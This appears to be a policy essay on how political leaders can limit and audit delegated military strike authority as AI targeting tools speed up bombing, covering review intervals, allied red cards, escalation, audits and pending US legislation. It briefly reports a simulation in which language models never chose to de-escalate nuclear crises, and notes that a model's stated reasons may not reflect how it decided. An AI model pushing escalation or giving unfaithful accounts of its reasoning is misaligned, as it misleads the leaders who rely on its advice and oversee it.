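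The Johnson administration, which reviewed targets in North Vietnam over lunch, also capped the number of sorties American aircraft could fly there. In October 2023, Israel limited how many civilians a day's strikes could endanger, but the high command dropped the limit after two days. In Kosovo, NATO's ambassadors had to agree before Clark could move on from air defenses to other targets. Leaders have sometimes paused bombing when no rule required it. Johnson did so for 37 days from Christmas Eve 1965 in the hope of peace talks, and by Lambeth's account NATO's leaders suspended attacks on Belgrade after the embassy bombing.

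Stock exchanges use circuit breakers, rules that suspend trading automatically. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed within minutes as computerized traders reacted to one another. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) describes how circuit breakers kept this "flash crash" from spreading further. Regulators set the thresholds in calm conditions, and nobody has to admit a mistake for trading to stop. Political leaders could set automatic pauses in strikes in the same way. But unlike a trading halt, which binds every trader, a pause in bombing binds only the side that adopts it.

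An enemy who knew what triggered a pause would also have a reason to invent casualties. A government could avoid this by basing the pause on its own findings, which can come quickly. Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that an American missile had hit the school in Minab. A narrow rule could have paused strikes only on buildings whose descriptions came from the same old records, until someone had looked at recent pictures of them.

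Küsters and Conradie (2026) support the minimum interval in *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"*, a paper for the European think tank cep. They want the European Union to prohibit its members' forces from acting on an AI-generated recommendation until a set review period has passed, but they don't propose a length for it. They argue that the errors in Minab and Gaza happened in cases that weren't too urgent for review. They are right about Minab, but they also treat it as nearly certain that the language model Claude picked out the school, which nobody has established.

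Requiring a waiting period delays strikes without reducing their number. With 420 nominations a day, roughly the pace in Iran in early March 2026, and a 24-hour wait, about 420 target folders would be waiting at any time, and staff would still have to finish 420 every day. Ten reviewers working ten hours each could spend about 14 minutes on each folder. To allow half an hour for each, leaders would have to cap the pace at 200 a day or find 11 more reviewers. At that rate, the one person left in Central Command's civilian-harm team could review 20 folders in a ten-hour day. Leaders who set a waiting period should therefore decide at the same time who will review the folders during it.

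### Twenty minutes or two

Waiting to strike a target that can move risks losing it. Suppose a mobile rocket launcher stays in one place for 30 minutes on average, and its chance of leaving in the next minute is the same however long it has been there. The length of its stay then follows an exponential distribution, and the share of launchers that will have left after *t* minutes is 1 − e^(−*t*/30).

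| Length of review | Launcher that stays 30 minutes on average | Headquarters that stays six hours on average | Bunker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 6 percent lost | under 1 percent | none |
| 10 minutes | 28 percent | 3 percent | none |
| 20 minutes | 49 percent | 5 percent | none |
| 60 minutes | 86 percent | 15 percent | none |

The weapon's travel time also matters. If an aircraft needs ten minutes to arrive, 28 percent of the launchers escape even with instant approval. With a 2-minute review 33 percent escape, and with a 20-minute review 63 percent do. The faster review therefore lets 30 fewer launchers in a hundred escape, compared with 42 fewer when travel time is ignored. A commander who wants to catch more launchers may do better to keep aircraft closer.

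Launcher crews usually drive off as soon as they have fired, so even a short review may take too long. But if a launcher gets away, staff may find it again the next day.

The table also omits the benefit of review, which is catching misidentified targets. Suppose that ten of every 100 vehicles nominated as launchers are civilian trucks, that trucks and launchers leave at the same rate, and that a 2-minute review spots two of the ten trucks while a 20-minute review spots eight. After the short review, aircraft would hit about 84 launchers and seven or eight trucks. After the long one, they would hit 46 launchers and one truck. If leaders chose the long review, aircraft would hit six or seven fewer trucks but also 38 fewer launchers.

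Most governments would choose a short review if launchers were about to fire at a city, but a long one looks much better if the launchers are moving behind a quiet front. This judgment is political, and leaders can make it in advance for a whole class of targets.

### Surprise, air defenses and empty buildings

Political leaders can mostly choose the pace of strikes on fixed targets such as bunkers, because these will still be there after a review, though there are exceptions. Many of the American targets in Iran were fixed.

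An attacker who wants surprise needs hundreds of bombs to land before the enemy can react. A daily cap on strikes would prevent that, but a minimum interval for review would not if the review ended before the first aircraft took off. A longer review lets more people learn of the plan, and Clark believed that an ally had leaked targets in 1999, so the group of reviewers should be small. By the third week of a war, a strike on most buildings would not be much of a surprise.

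An attacker usually has to strike air defenses early because they endanger every later flight. Many are also mobile. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, a RUSI paper (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026), points out that staffs have to identify an enemy radar quickly when it starts to transmit. A radar that switches off and drives away after ten minutes is like the launcher in the example. Leaders can exempt air defenses from a cap and give the exemption an expiry date. Without an expiry date, commanders would have an incentive to describe other targets as air defenses.

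Some buildings matter only for what is inside them, like the two Yugoslav interior ministry buildings that had been emptied by the time cruise missiles hit them in 1999. Satellite photographs taken shortly before the American attack on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 showed a line of trucks at the Fordow site, and it isn't publicly known what they carried. If leaders want to destroy a runway, it doesn't matter to them whether the enemy has cleared it first, and striking it empty is safer for people on the ground. If they want to destroy the missiles in a shed or kill the generals at a meeting, they should treat the target as mobile.

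### The June 2025 strike

On the night of 21 June 2025, seven American B-2 bombers flew east from Missouri and dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs on Fordow and Natanz, while a submarine fired cruise missiles at a third site, Isfahan. Other bombers had flown west over the Pacific as a decoy. General Caine said Iran's fighters never took off. The attack lasted about 25 minutes.

In RUSI's *The Hour That Worked*, the independent researcher Burak Oktenli compares this operation with the 2026 campaign. He argues that the lead pilot over Fordow had almost nothing left to decide. Engineers had spent years developing and testing a bomb for deeply buried targets, and planners had worked out how many each site needed. Oktenli doesn't call this delegated authority, because the crews had so little discretion. His point is that people made the hard judgments earlier, when they had the time and information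 to make them well.

He argues that in the 2026 campaign, software had cut the targeting cycle to seconds and removed the time when someone would have checked the nine-year-old data on the Minab school. He wants NATO to require someone to confirm that the data is current before any attack, and to make that step open to inspection before deployment.

Oktenli answers two objections. The first is that a few nuclear sites, watched for years, are much easier to strike correctly than a long list of targets across a country. He accepts that this explains part of the difference, but replies that the school wasn't hard to find, and that the process failed because no step in it required anyone to ask whether the old data was still accurate. The second is that no army can script most of its operations in advance. He agrees, and says he is asking only for a checkpoint, however fast operations move.

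But the school was struck on the first day of the 2026 campaign, in an opening attack that planners had prepared for months and sometimes years. That attack was the part of the campaign that most resembled the June operation. Haste at the end probably did some harm, but the record had been wrong long before then. Oktenli also relies on Admiral Cooper's remark about turning hours into seconds, which was mainly about searching data. The claim that speed removed the check is Oktenli's inference, not a published finding.

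Oktenli mentions the bombing of the Chinese Embassy only to show that such errors are older than AI. The bombing is also evidence against a simple checkpoint, because the embassy passed several checks as a target and would have passed another that used the same records.

The success of the June strike is weak evidence too. Suppose one target folder in a thousand contains a serious mistake. An attack on three sites would then avoid any mistake 99.7 percent of the time, however long planners had spent on the folders. A president can also personally consider each of three sites, which nobody could do with a thousand.

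Oktenli's narrower demand still holds despite these problems, because someone should have been required to ask how old the information about the school was. A minimum interval would be most useful if the order also specified what staff must do before the interval ends.

### Red cards at machine speed

Allies also need time before a strike to check that it meets their own terms for joining the coalition. Intimacies of Remote Warfare, a research project at Utrecht University, summarizes a 2019 article by Jacobsen and Saugmann on red card holders, the officials who make sure that their country's forces keep to those terms. Each holder and a team of legal and intelligence experts ask whether their government's mandate and the law permit a strike, whether they want to carry it out, and whether they can do so with the weapons available.

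Oktenli argues that an ally can refuse a proposed target only if a person has time to see the target, the intelligence and the legal basis. If software cuts that time to seconds, the ally keeps its formal right to refuse, known as a red card, but can no longer use it. He says that NATO's current standards don't explain how a red card should work in such a system.

Deciding in advance which strikes to refuse could be part of the answer. Chirac and Blair did this in 1999 when they reserved for themselves decisions on strikes in Montenegro and flights from British bases, and software could apply both rules instantly. The software could have applied France's objection to striking the party headquarters in Belgrade only if someone had recorded that the building contained television studios.

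For targets that need a person's judgment, the coalition has to decide whether the program should treat a holder's failure to answer within, say, ten minutes as consent or refusal. Refusal is the safer rule. It would keep only that country's forces out of the strike, and an ally with no objection could still carry it out. If the default is consent, a country could end up taking part in an attack because its lawyer was still reviewing another target.

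A red card was easier to understand when it meant keeping a country's aircraft on the ground. In a shared targeting network, a German radar might find a target that an American program ranks and a British drone attacks. Germany could refuse to fire, but it would already have supplied the data. The allies would have to agree on whether supplying data counts as taking part in the strike. If it does, Germany's interval would have to come before the data left its system.

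Tollast and colleagues warn that when allies use separate systems, one ally may mark a site as dangerous to civilians while another ally's system lists it as a legitimate target. One country could use its red card to refuse a strike, and another could then bomb the same building without having seen the objection. Allies who want red cards to work should share their reasons for refusing a target as well as their target lists.

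### Slowing down alone

NATO Allied Command Transformation, the headquarters that plans the alliance's future forces, calls the delay between receiving information and deciding on it the "greatest vulnerability" on today's battlefield. Its examples include drone swarms and salvos of ballistic missiles. It is right about defense against incoming weapons, and any sensible limit on the pace of strikes would exempt such defense. But these examples don't show that NATO needs to attack targets such as barracks within an hour.

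A stronger argument for speed in attack concerns war with an equally strong enemy. *Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict*, an article from JAPCC, a NATO-linked air power center, calls for fast, highly automated targeting at lower levels, with central control kept for strategic targets where appropriate. Its author, a retired air vice-marshal, is listed as affiliated with Oracle, a software company with an interest in automation, but his concern about such a war is reasonable.

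Tollast and colleagues examined the targets British forces would face in fighting a Russian combined arms army, a formation of several divisions. One such army recently had 170 drone crews. The headquarters of a full-strength army would provide at least 40 to 45 targets, including fallback sites, and the whole force might contain thousands, many moving or hiding. Targets would often be lost during a long review, more often than in Iran, where about a third of the targets were dynamic.

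A low cap also gives an enemy time to make repairs. If an enemy has 100 radar sites and can repair ten a day, an attacker who can strike all 100 at once brings the network down on the first day. With a cap of 20 strikes a day it takes nine days, and with a cap of ten the network never falls. This doesn't apply to targets the enemy can't repair during the war, such as a large factory.

Tollast and colleagues nevertheless doubt that speed wins wars. They argue that fast, decentralized targeting can wear an enemy down without defeating it, because units strike what they happen to find and neglect what the enemy's forces depend on. They note that the campaigns in Gaza and Iran were historic in speed and scale, but that neither could yet count as a strategic victory. There may be many other reasons for those results. They also cite a European general who hopes to identify 3,000 targets a day,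 one every 29 seconds, but he would still need to know which ones mattered.

The team building Britain's new targeting network, the Digital Targeting Web, hopes to avoid choosing between speed and safeguards. One of its principles is that "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". Tollast and colleagues reply that safeguards can't speed up targeting any more than friction can speed up a moving object. That is slightly too strict, since lawyers who settle a port's legal status before a war save time during it. But checks that staff have to make on the day do slow targeting, and leaders should admit this.

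### When both sides are fast

If two enemies both rely on fast systems, a mistake could spread before anyone can intervene. In April 2011, the pricing programs of two booksellers on Amazon reacted to each other until a biology textbook was listed at $23.7 million. One seller eventually noticed before anyone had bought the book.

Altmann and Sauer fear that two swarms of autonomous drones could start fighting by accident during a crisis. If the swarms operated close together and were programmed to react to an attack within a split second, one side's software might mistake a glint of sunlight for a rocket and fire, and the other side's would fire back. Paul Scharre calls this danger a "flash war". No one could test the interaction beforehand, because rivals don't train their weapons together. During the Cold War, both superpowers received false warnings of nuclear attack, but people had at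 least several minutes to double-check them.

An article from NDU Press (2023), the US National Defense University's publisher, distinguishes accidental escalation, which follows from events nobody intended, from inadvertent escalation, in which one side acts on purpose but doesn't expect the other to see the act as an escalation. The misread glint would be an example of an accident, while a deliberate strike on a radar that also warns the enemy of nuclear attack could cause inadvertent escalation. An automatic pause might interrupt the accident, but a political decision between phases is better suited to the radar strike because leaders can ask beforehand how the enemy will understand it.

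The evidence for these fears comes mostly from analogies and games. In a RAND war game that Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues describe in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. To show resolve, players also changed how much autonomy their systems had. The researchers thought machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those showing that an opponent wants to back down. A leader who gives machines more control to look determined could therefore miss an enemy's attempt to de-escalate. One war game shows that inadvertent escalation can happen with particular players in a particular scenario, but not how likely it is.

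Michael Horowitz examined speed and crisis stability in a 2019 article and in a talk, GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) counts speed among several risks but argues that the effect of AI will depend fundamentally on second-strike capabilities, meaning a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. This makes sense, because a government that is sure it can retaliate has time to check an alarm. Governments that lack this assurance may most need a pause and also be most afraid to take it.

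Küsters and Conradie describe a 2026 simulation in which three language models played out nuclear crises. None ever chose to accommodate the other side or withdraw, even under acute pressure. AI companies have since released newer models, and a simulated crisis is a poor guide to a real one. But if the result holds, slowing the pace of strikes would not be enough, because leaders with an hour to think could still receive advice that favors escalation. There is also little agreement about whether unmanned weapons make leaders more willing to use force, and RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026) describes the effect as still unclear.

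The 2026 campaign in Iran doesn't test the theory well, because Altmann and Sauer expect runaway escalation only where both sides have such weapons, and Iran had nothing comparable to the American targeting system. A cap on bombing also wouldn't prevent the swarm accident, which begins with a defensive reaction. Keeping the drones apart in a crisis might prevent it. A drone flying at 50 metres a second covers one kilometre in 20 seconds and 30 kilometres in ten minutes, so distance gives people time to react that doesn't depend on how the drones are programmed. Altmann and Sauer consider an agreement to keep autonomous weapons apart, but doubt that capable states would accept the loss of military power.

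### Limits an enemy can count

Any agreement on pace would be hard to verify. Küsters and Conradie argue that a promise the enemy can't verify is "cheap talk", which disadvantages the side that keeps it and gives the other no reason to change. Nuclear treaties relied on satellites and inspectors who could count missiles, but nobody can count the safeguards inside a program. Altmann and Sauer point out that the difference between a remotely controlled weapon and an autonomous one may be a checkbox on a screen. No state would let a rival inspect its software, and even if one did, it could change the software back within minutes.

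Outsiders could at least partly verify a daily cap on strikes or a pause, because the country under attack can count explosions and commercial satellites can photograph many of the craters. They could not verify a minimum interval between nominating a target and striking it, because they don't know when a staff nominated a building or whether anyone reviewed it.

Even a visible limit can lead to disputes. In March 2025 Russia and Ukraine each agreed, in talks with the United States, to stop attacking energy sites for 30 days, and they soon accused each other of breaking the agreement. To limit the pace of strikes, both sides would also have to agree on how to count them, such as whether ten drones are one strike or ten.

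Altmann and Sauer suggest checking intervals after the event. Weapons would carry a "glass box" that securely records the data passing between the machine and its operators, and a state accused of breaking the rules would give the encrypted records to an international body. Targeting software could also record the time of each nomination and approval. This might work in an inquiry after a war, but a government is unlikely to give outsiders a record of how it chooses targets while the war continues.

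More modest agreements between rivals have worked. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement to reduce dangerous encounters between their navies. The agreement has not kept up with technology. CNAS (2024), an American think tank, notes that a Russian fighter that dumped fuel and flew in front of an American drone would have violated it if the drone had carried a crew.

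CNAS and the Hoover Institution later ran a war game about such encounters with China. According to Breaking Defense, the participants concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for drones and unmanned vessels even if China refuses them, or accepts them and then cheats. Those rules mainly prevent collisions, and a country that follows them gives up little military advantage. Waiting a day to check a fixed building usually gives up little too, so a government could adopt that rule without a promise from its enemy. A one-sided 20-minute wait before striking mobile launchers would be much harder to keep, because the enemy would gain from every launcher that drove away.

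## How can political leaders check how delegated authority was used?

A government that orders its forces to wait a day before bombing a building, sets rules for striking a class of bridges, or caps deaths still has to find out whether its forces complied. Peter Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003) treats delegation as a monitoring problem. He took his theory from economists who study what happens when an employer hires someone who knows the work better and cannot be watched all day.

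Feaver calls it "working" when officers do what political leaders want in the way those leaders want it done, and "shirking" when officers follow their own preferences instead. An officer who lowers a strike's estimated deaths from 32 to 29 so that it won't go to Washington for approval is shirking, even if he is diligent.

Leaders choose how closely to monitor officers. Monitoring takes time and can slow a war, so leaders do less of it when they believe officers share their goals. Officers weigh what they would gain by doing things their own way against the chance that leaders will notice and punish them. In the simplest model, an officer follows a rule when *p* × *c* > *g*, where *p* is the chance of punishment, *c* is what he would lose if punished and *g* is what he would gain by breaking the rule. If he would lose 20 times what he would gain, a chance of punishment above one in 20 is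 enough to make him comply.

Most officers would say they follow orders because they believe in doing so. Feaver's theory allows for that, since an officer who dislikes disobedience gains less from it. The theory also explains why watching officers may not be enough. Feaver argued that American officers shirked more in the 1990s, even though leaders watched them closely, partly because the officers didn't expect Clinton, who had avoided service in Vietnam, to punish them.

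### Software keeps records and fears nothing

Software makes it much easier to monitor how delegated authority is used, because a program can store the time, source and author of every target nomination. But Feaver's inequality doesn't apply to the program itself, because nobody can punish a program such as Maven. When a check finds that a program has broken a rule, people can only repair it, restrict it or switch it off.

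That loss is smaller than it sounds because software repeats its mistakes. An officer may misjudge a truck because he is tired, but a program that misjudges one will probably misjudge similar trucks too. A single error is therefore a reason to search the records for every target the program classified in the same way.

Punishment still works on the people around the program if leaders can tell who did what. In April 2000 the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six over the bombing of the Chinese Embassy. With AI involved, an analyst can blame the program, the company can point to the data, as Palantir did after Minab, and the commander can blame both. A Pentagon official told CNN that responsibility rests with "the human operator and the chain of command", as Lyngaas reported. That principle is right, but the blame could easily fall on an operator who had 20 seconds to decide. A bill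 from Senator Adam Schiff would require a designated commander to answer for each engagement or class of engagements, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). This would expose the commander who set the pace to punishment as much as the operator.

### What a log should contain

A log lets leaders trace each strike back to the rule that allowed it. An entry for the imaginary bridge might look like this.

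| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Authority | Southern bridges, third version, signed by the defense minister on 4 May, expires 18 May |
| Nomination | Name and version of the program, 21:10 on 9 May |
| Evidence | Two reports of army trucks, and an image from 8 May |
| Expected harm | Two civilian deaths |
| Approval | Air commander; opened the folder at 21:31 and approved it at 21:44 |
| Result | Span down, one driver dead, not known whether he was a soldier |

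Leaders can learn little from one log entry, but thousands of entries can reveal habits, such as approving strikes in 20 seconds or adjusting death estimates to stay under a limit. If the limit is 30 deaths and the log contains 60 strikes with estimates from 25 to 29 but only four from 30 to 34, a minister should ask why.

The log also has to identify the software that contributed to each strike. Just Security reports that Stanley, in a sworn declaration about 2,000 targets in Iran, said a version of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had contributed to Maven's work. CNN's sources had named Claude. Both models may have been involved, but outsiders can't tell which one contributed to which strikes, and the Pentagon should be able to.

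Recording a program's reasons is harder. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that a conventional planning staff has built-in checks and balances, while it is almost impossible to understand how an AI system reached its decision. A language model will give a reason if asked, but the reason may not describe how it arrived at the answer. Keeping the exact version of the model and all its inputs is safer. An investigator could then rerun it without, say, the nine-year-old label on a building, and see whether the building still ranked near the top.

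### Reports that certain events trigger

In a 1984 article on how the American Congress oversees federal agencies, Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished police patrols, in which overseers look for problems themselves, from fire alarms, in which they wait for others to report them. Feaver applied the distinction to armed forces. Reporters, aid workers and rival military services all raise alarms, and leaders can create more by listing events that an officer must report to them within a day. The list might include a strike that hit something other than what the target folder described, a strike that killed more than twice as many people as estimated, and any attack on a place on the no-strike list.

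Officers have good reasons not to report their own failures, so the best triggers are events that somebody else can also see. For example, a drone's camera records a second explosion whether or not its crew mentions it. Protecting people who report others also helps, and Schiff's bill includes such protection, according to Gizmodo. Near misses should also be triggers, because they can reveal problems with a target folder before anyone is killed, as when a pilot breaks off an attack after seeing a school bus.

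### Auditing 150 strikes

Alarms miss breaches that nobody outside the headquarters could notice, such as approving a target on one source when the order required two. To find those, someone has to examine strikes that seem to have gone well.

If 2 percent of strikes break the rules, the probability that 150 strikes chosen at random all follow them is 0.98^150, or about 0.048. An audit of 150 random strikes therefore has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one breach. The size of the campaign hardly matters if it is much larger than the sample, so an audit of 150 strikes is about as informative for a campaign of 13,000 strikes as for one of 100,000. The number of strikes that must be audited rises steeply as breaches become rarer.

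| Strikes that break the rules | Chance that 150 audits find at least one | Audits needed for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | over 99.9 percent | 29 |
| 2 percent | 95 percent | 149 |
| 1 percent | 78 percent | 299 |
| 0.1 percent | 14 percent | 2,995 |

If each audit takes four hours, 150 audits would take 600 hours, or 15 weeks of full-time work for the one person left on Central Command's civilian-harm team. That is more than twice as long as the main bombing campaign in Iran lasted.

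The same method can test the filter that picks out politically sensitive targets for leaders. In the earlier example, the filter caught 95 percent of these targets but each day missed 1.5 among the roughly 950 nominations it let through. Auditors would have to read about 1,900 of those nominations, or two days' worth, for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one miss. That is tedious, but a government could do it once a month.

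An audit of a sample of strikes can find no breaches even when the campaign included many. If auditors check 150 strikes and find no breach, the true rate could still be about 2 percent, or about 260 breaches in a campaign of 13,000 strikes. If they find one breach, the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 4 percent.

A random sample is also likely to miss a single disastrous strike. An audit of 150 of the 13,000 strikes would have had about one chance in 87 of including the one that hit the school in Minab. Auditors should therefore examine every strike after which someone credibly reports civilian deaths, along with many of those whose estimates fell just under a limit, and draw a random sample from the rest. Random sampling also does little to deter an officer from breaking a rule once, but if he does it 50 times, the chance that a sample of 150 includes at least one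 of his breaches rises to 44 percent.

The calculation assumes that an auditor recognizes every breach he examines. If he recognizes half, a true rate of 2 percent looks like 1 percent, and his chance of finding at least one breach drops to 78 percent. He may find nothing if he works from the same records as the people who approved the strike. An auditor of the Minab strike, for example, would have needed a recent photograph.

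An average can also hide the conditions in which a program fails. Just Security reports that in early tests Maven correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and that Maven's rate fell to 30 percent in snow. An audit that pooled a year's strikes would average winter and summer results together.

Political leaders also cannot learn from an audit whether a rule is a good one. All 50 strikes on Iraqi leaders in 2003 failed, yet they might all have passed an audit, since they fitted an approved class and their estimates apparently stayed under the limit.

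### Investigating a disaster

After a strike like the one on Minab, leaders need an investigator who can see the logs and question witnesses. Gary Corn, a former lawyer for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told CNN that the central question would be whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI system that had handled it. The remedy depends on the answer. Just Security cites reporting that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike. If they did, Feaver's remedy of punishment fits. If the warnings never reached them, punishing them would not fix the problem, and somebody has to connect the databases.

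The investigator also has to be independent of whoever made the decisions in question. Hegseth chose a general from outside Central Command, but he had cut the civilian-harm teams himself, and his department decides when to publish. American civil aviation has a better system. A board that does not answer to the airline regulator investigates crashes and usually publishes a preliminary report within about 30 days. On that schedule, a preliminary report on Minab would have appeared at the end of March, while American forces were still bombing Iran using the same records.

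### Authority that runs out

Busy leaders often neither renew nor end an authority, so it lapses if it has an end date and continues if it doesn't. In October 2002 Congress authorized war against Saddam Hussein's Iraq with no end date. American troops captured Hussein in 2003, but the law stayed in force. In 2020 the first Trump administration cited it as part of its legal basis for killing Qassem Soleimani, an Iranian general. Congress repealed it only in December 2025, in the 2026 defense act.

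A government can also argue that an end date doesn't apply. The US War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to stop fighting after 60 days, with a possible 30-day extension to withdraw, unless Congress has authorized the war. The bombing in Kosovo lasted 78 days, and President Clinton's lawyers argued that Congress had in effect authorized it by funding it.

Leaders can also come to renew delegated authority out of habit. One way to prevent this is to require the renewal order they sign to state how many strikes officers have made under the authority, how many deaths the officers forecast, how many deaths have been credibly reported, and what the audits found.

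Withdrawing authority early is harder than it was when a minister could telephone one general. Staffs may have loaded an approved class of targets into software at a dozen headquarters, and a drone that has lost its link keeps its old limits until its time runs out. A simple safeguard is for the software to block approvals under a class unless the minister's office has confirmed that class in the past 24 hours. If the office is destroyed or unreachable, defense against incoming missiles should continue, but attacks on bridges can wait.

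### The American checks

The American offices that would do most of this checking have shrunk. Just Security notes that the Pentagon's civilian-harm policies formally remain in force, but Hegseth's cuts left few people to carry them out. In 2025, Hegseth also cut about half the staff of the Pentagon's office for operational testing, which checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. The latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to Liang. In his first week back in office, Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general, who investigates the department from within, and more than a dozen inspectors general at other agencies.

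The presidential memorandum of June 2026 does little to replace them. Edwards's *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (2026) lists its four pillars as adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. By her summary, the accountability pillar forbids the use of AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance. These protections are worthwhile for Americans but don't concern strikes abroad. AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes another passage, which directs the Pentagon to adopt AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". Gokmen's *Trump signs 'historic directive' on AI in National Security Enterprise* (2026) quotes the White House's promise of "clear lines of accountability". Clear lines can help investigators identify whom to question, but someone still has to order an investigation.

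The 2026 defense act held back a quarter of Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon gave Congress unedited video of its strikes on boats suspected of carrying drugs. That is a direct way to obtain records of how delegated authority was used, but the act's AI provisions mostly concern future developments. Section 1535 sets up a steering committee of senior officials to study how advanced AI may develop and how the military might use it, and to report by the start of 2027, according to ARI, an advocacy group that lobbied for the provision. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that the act gives the committee no staff or budget of its own, so its busy members may hand the work to subordinates.

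The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the next act goes further, covering AI used in targeting as well as autonomous weapons. Systems would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a central repository would collect failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Personnel would train to question and override the software. The testing office, whose budget the administration wants to cut by two-thirds that same year, would check that systems work against an enemy who adapts. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) also lists a report on the Pentagon's progress with its civilian-harm policy and a section on oversight of the rules of engagement.

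The House version would extend the directive on autonomous weapons to software for planning, choosing targets and matching weapons to them, and require that people be able to audit that software. Bill Bender, a retired general and former Air Force chief information officer, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that such systems need congressional oversight "at a minimum". He worried more that lawmakers would be slow to loosen the restrictions as the technology improved.

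Just Security finds that none of the Senate bills requires a review after a strike in which AI contributed to civilian harm, and that none addresses the pace of operations. Most of the reporting the bills require concerns technical failures, so if an officer approves a bad target nomination in 20 seconds and the software works as designed, the incident might never enter the repository.

These rules are not law yet. The committee approved its bill by 18 votes to 9, but on 14 July the full Senate voted 50 to 46 to begin debate, short of the 60 votes required. The House passed its own version by 216 to 212 eight days later. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reported in November that staff from the two committees were negotiating a compromise, and the talks were continuing at the end of the month. If Congress passes nothing by 3 January 2027, both bills expire.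 Democrats won both chambers in November, so the work would start again under Senator Jack Reed, who co-wrote the proposal that the Senate committee largely adopted.

If the witnesses at the September hearing that Oliverio covered were right to doubt human approval, checks after the strike matter more. Those checks are the least developed part of the bills.

### Leaders who would rather not know

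A leader may delegate to avoid blame. He can take credit for a successful strike because he ordered the war, but if a strike kills children, he can blame the officer who chose the target. Such a leader would not want an audit, since it would produce evidence of what he should have known. This is a weakness in Feaver's theory, in which leaders monitor less when monitoring is more burdensome. Software can make monitoring almost effortless, but it doesn't reduce the political damage from what monitoring uncovers.

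Recent American practice, such as the delay to the Minab report, gives the objection plenty of support. Lawmakers also have to enforce reporting requirements. The Senate bill would withhold a quarter of the travel money for Hegseth's office until he delivers seven documents. None of them is about AI, and one had been due since December 2024.

No procedure can make a leader curious about how delegated authority was used, but some can make the results harder to ignore. A leader who has to sign a renewal of that authority that states the death toll can't later claim that nobody told him. Procedures also help people who want to investigate. Adam Smith, the Democrat in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee, has promised more public testimony and a revived investigations subcommittee, but he can obtain logs only if someone kept them. The best argument for requiring records by law while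 the party in power still has little interest in reading them is that its opponents may take over the committees, as they are about to do in Washington.

If the legislature, like political leaders, is content not to know how delegated authority was used, the objection holds. Allies, courts and journalists can still act, but they rarely have access to the logs.

### What a later check can't undo

Checking after a strike can't undo it. If an attack on a radar leads a nuclear power to think that its deterrent is the next target, an audit two weeks later will come too late to affect its response. Fast findings help a little, because a government that learns why it bombed an embassy can explain the mistake while the other side is still deciding how to respond. But China did not accept the American explanation for the 1999 bombing of its embassy in Belgrade. For strikes where one mistake could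 widen a war, leaders need to decide beforehand or put a lock on the weapon.

For most strikes, the value of a check depends on how soon its findings change later strikes. If there are 220 strikes a day and 2 percent break the rules, 44 more breaches occur before anyone can act on the findings of a ten-day audit, compared with about nine for a two-day audit.
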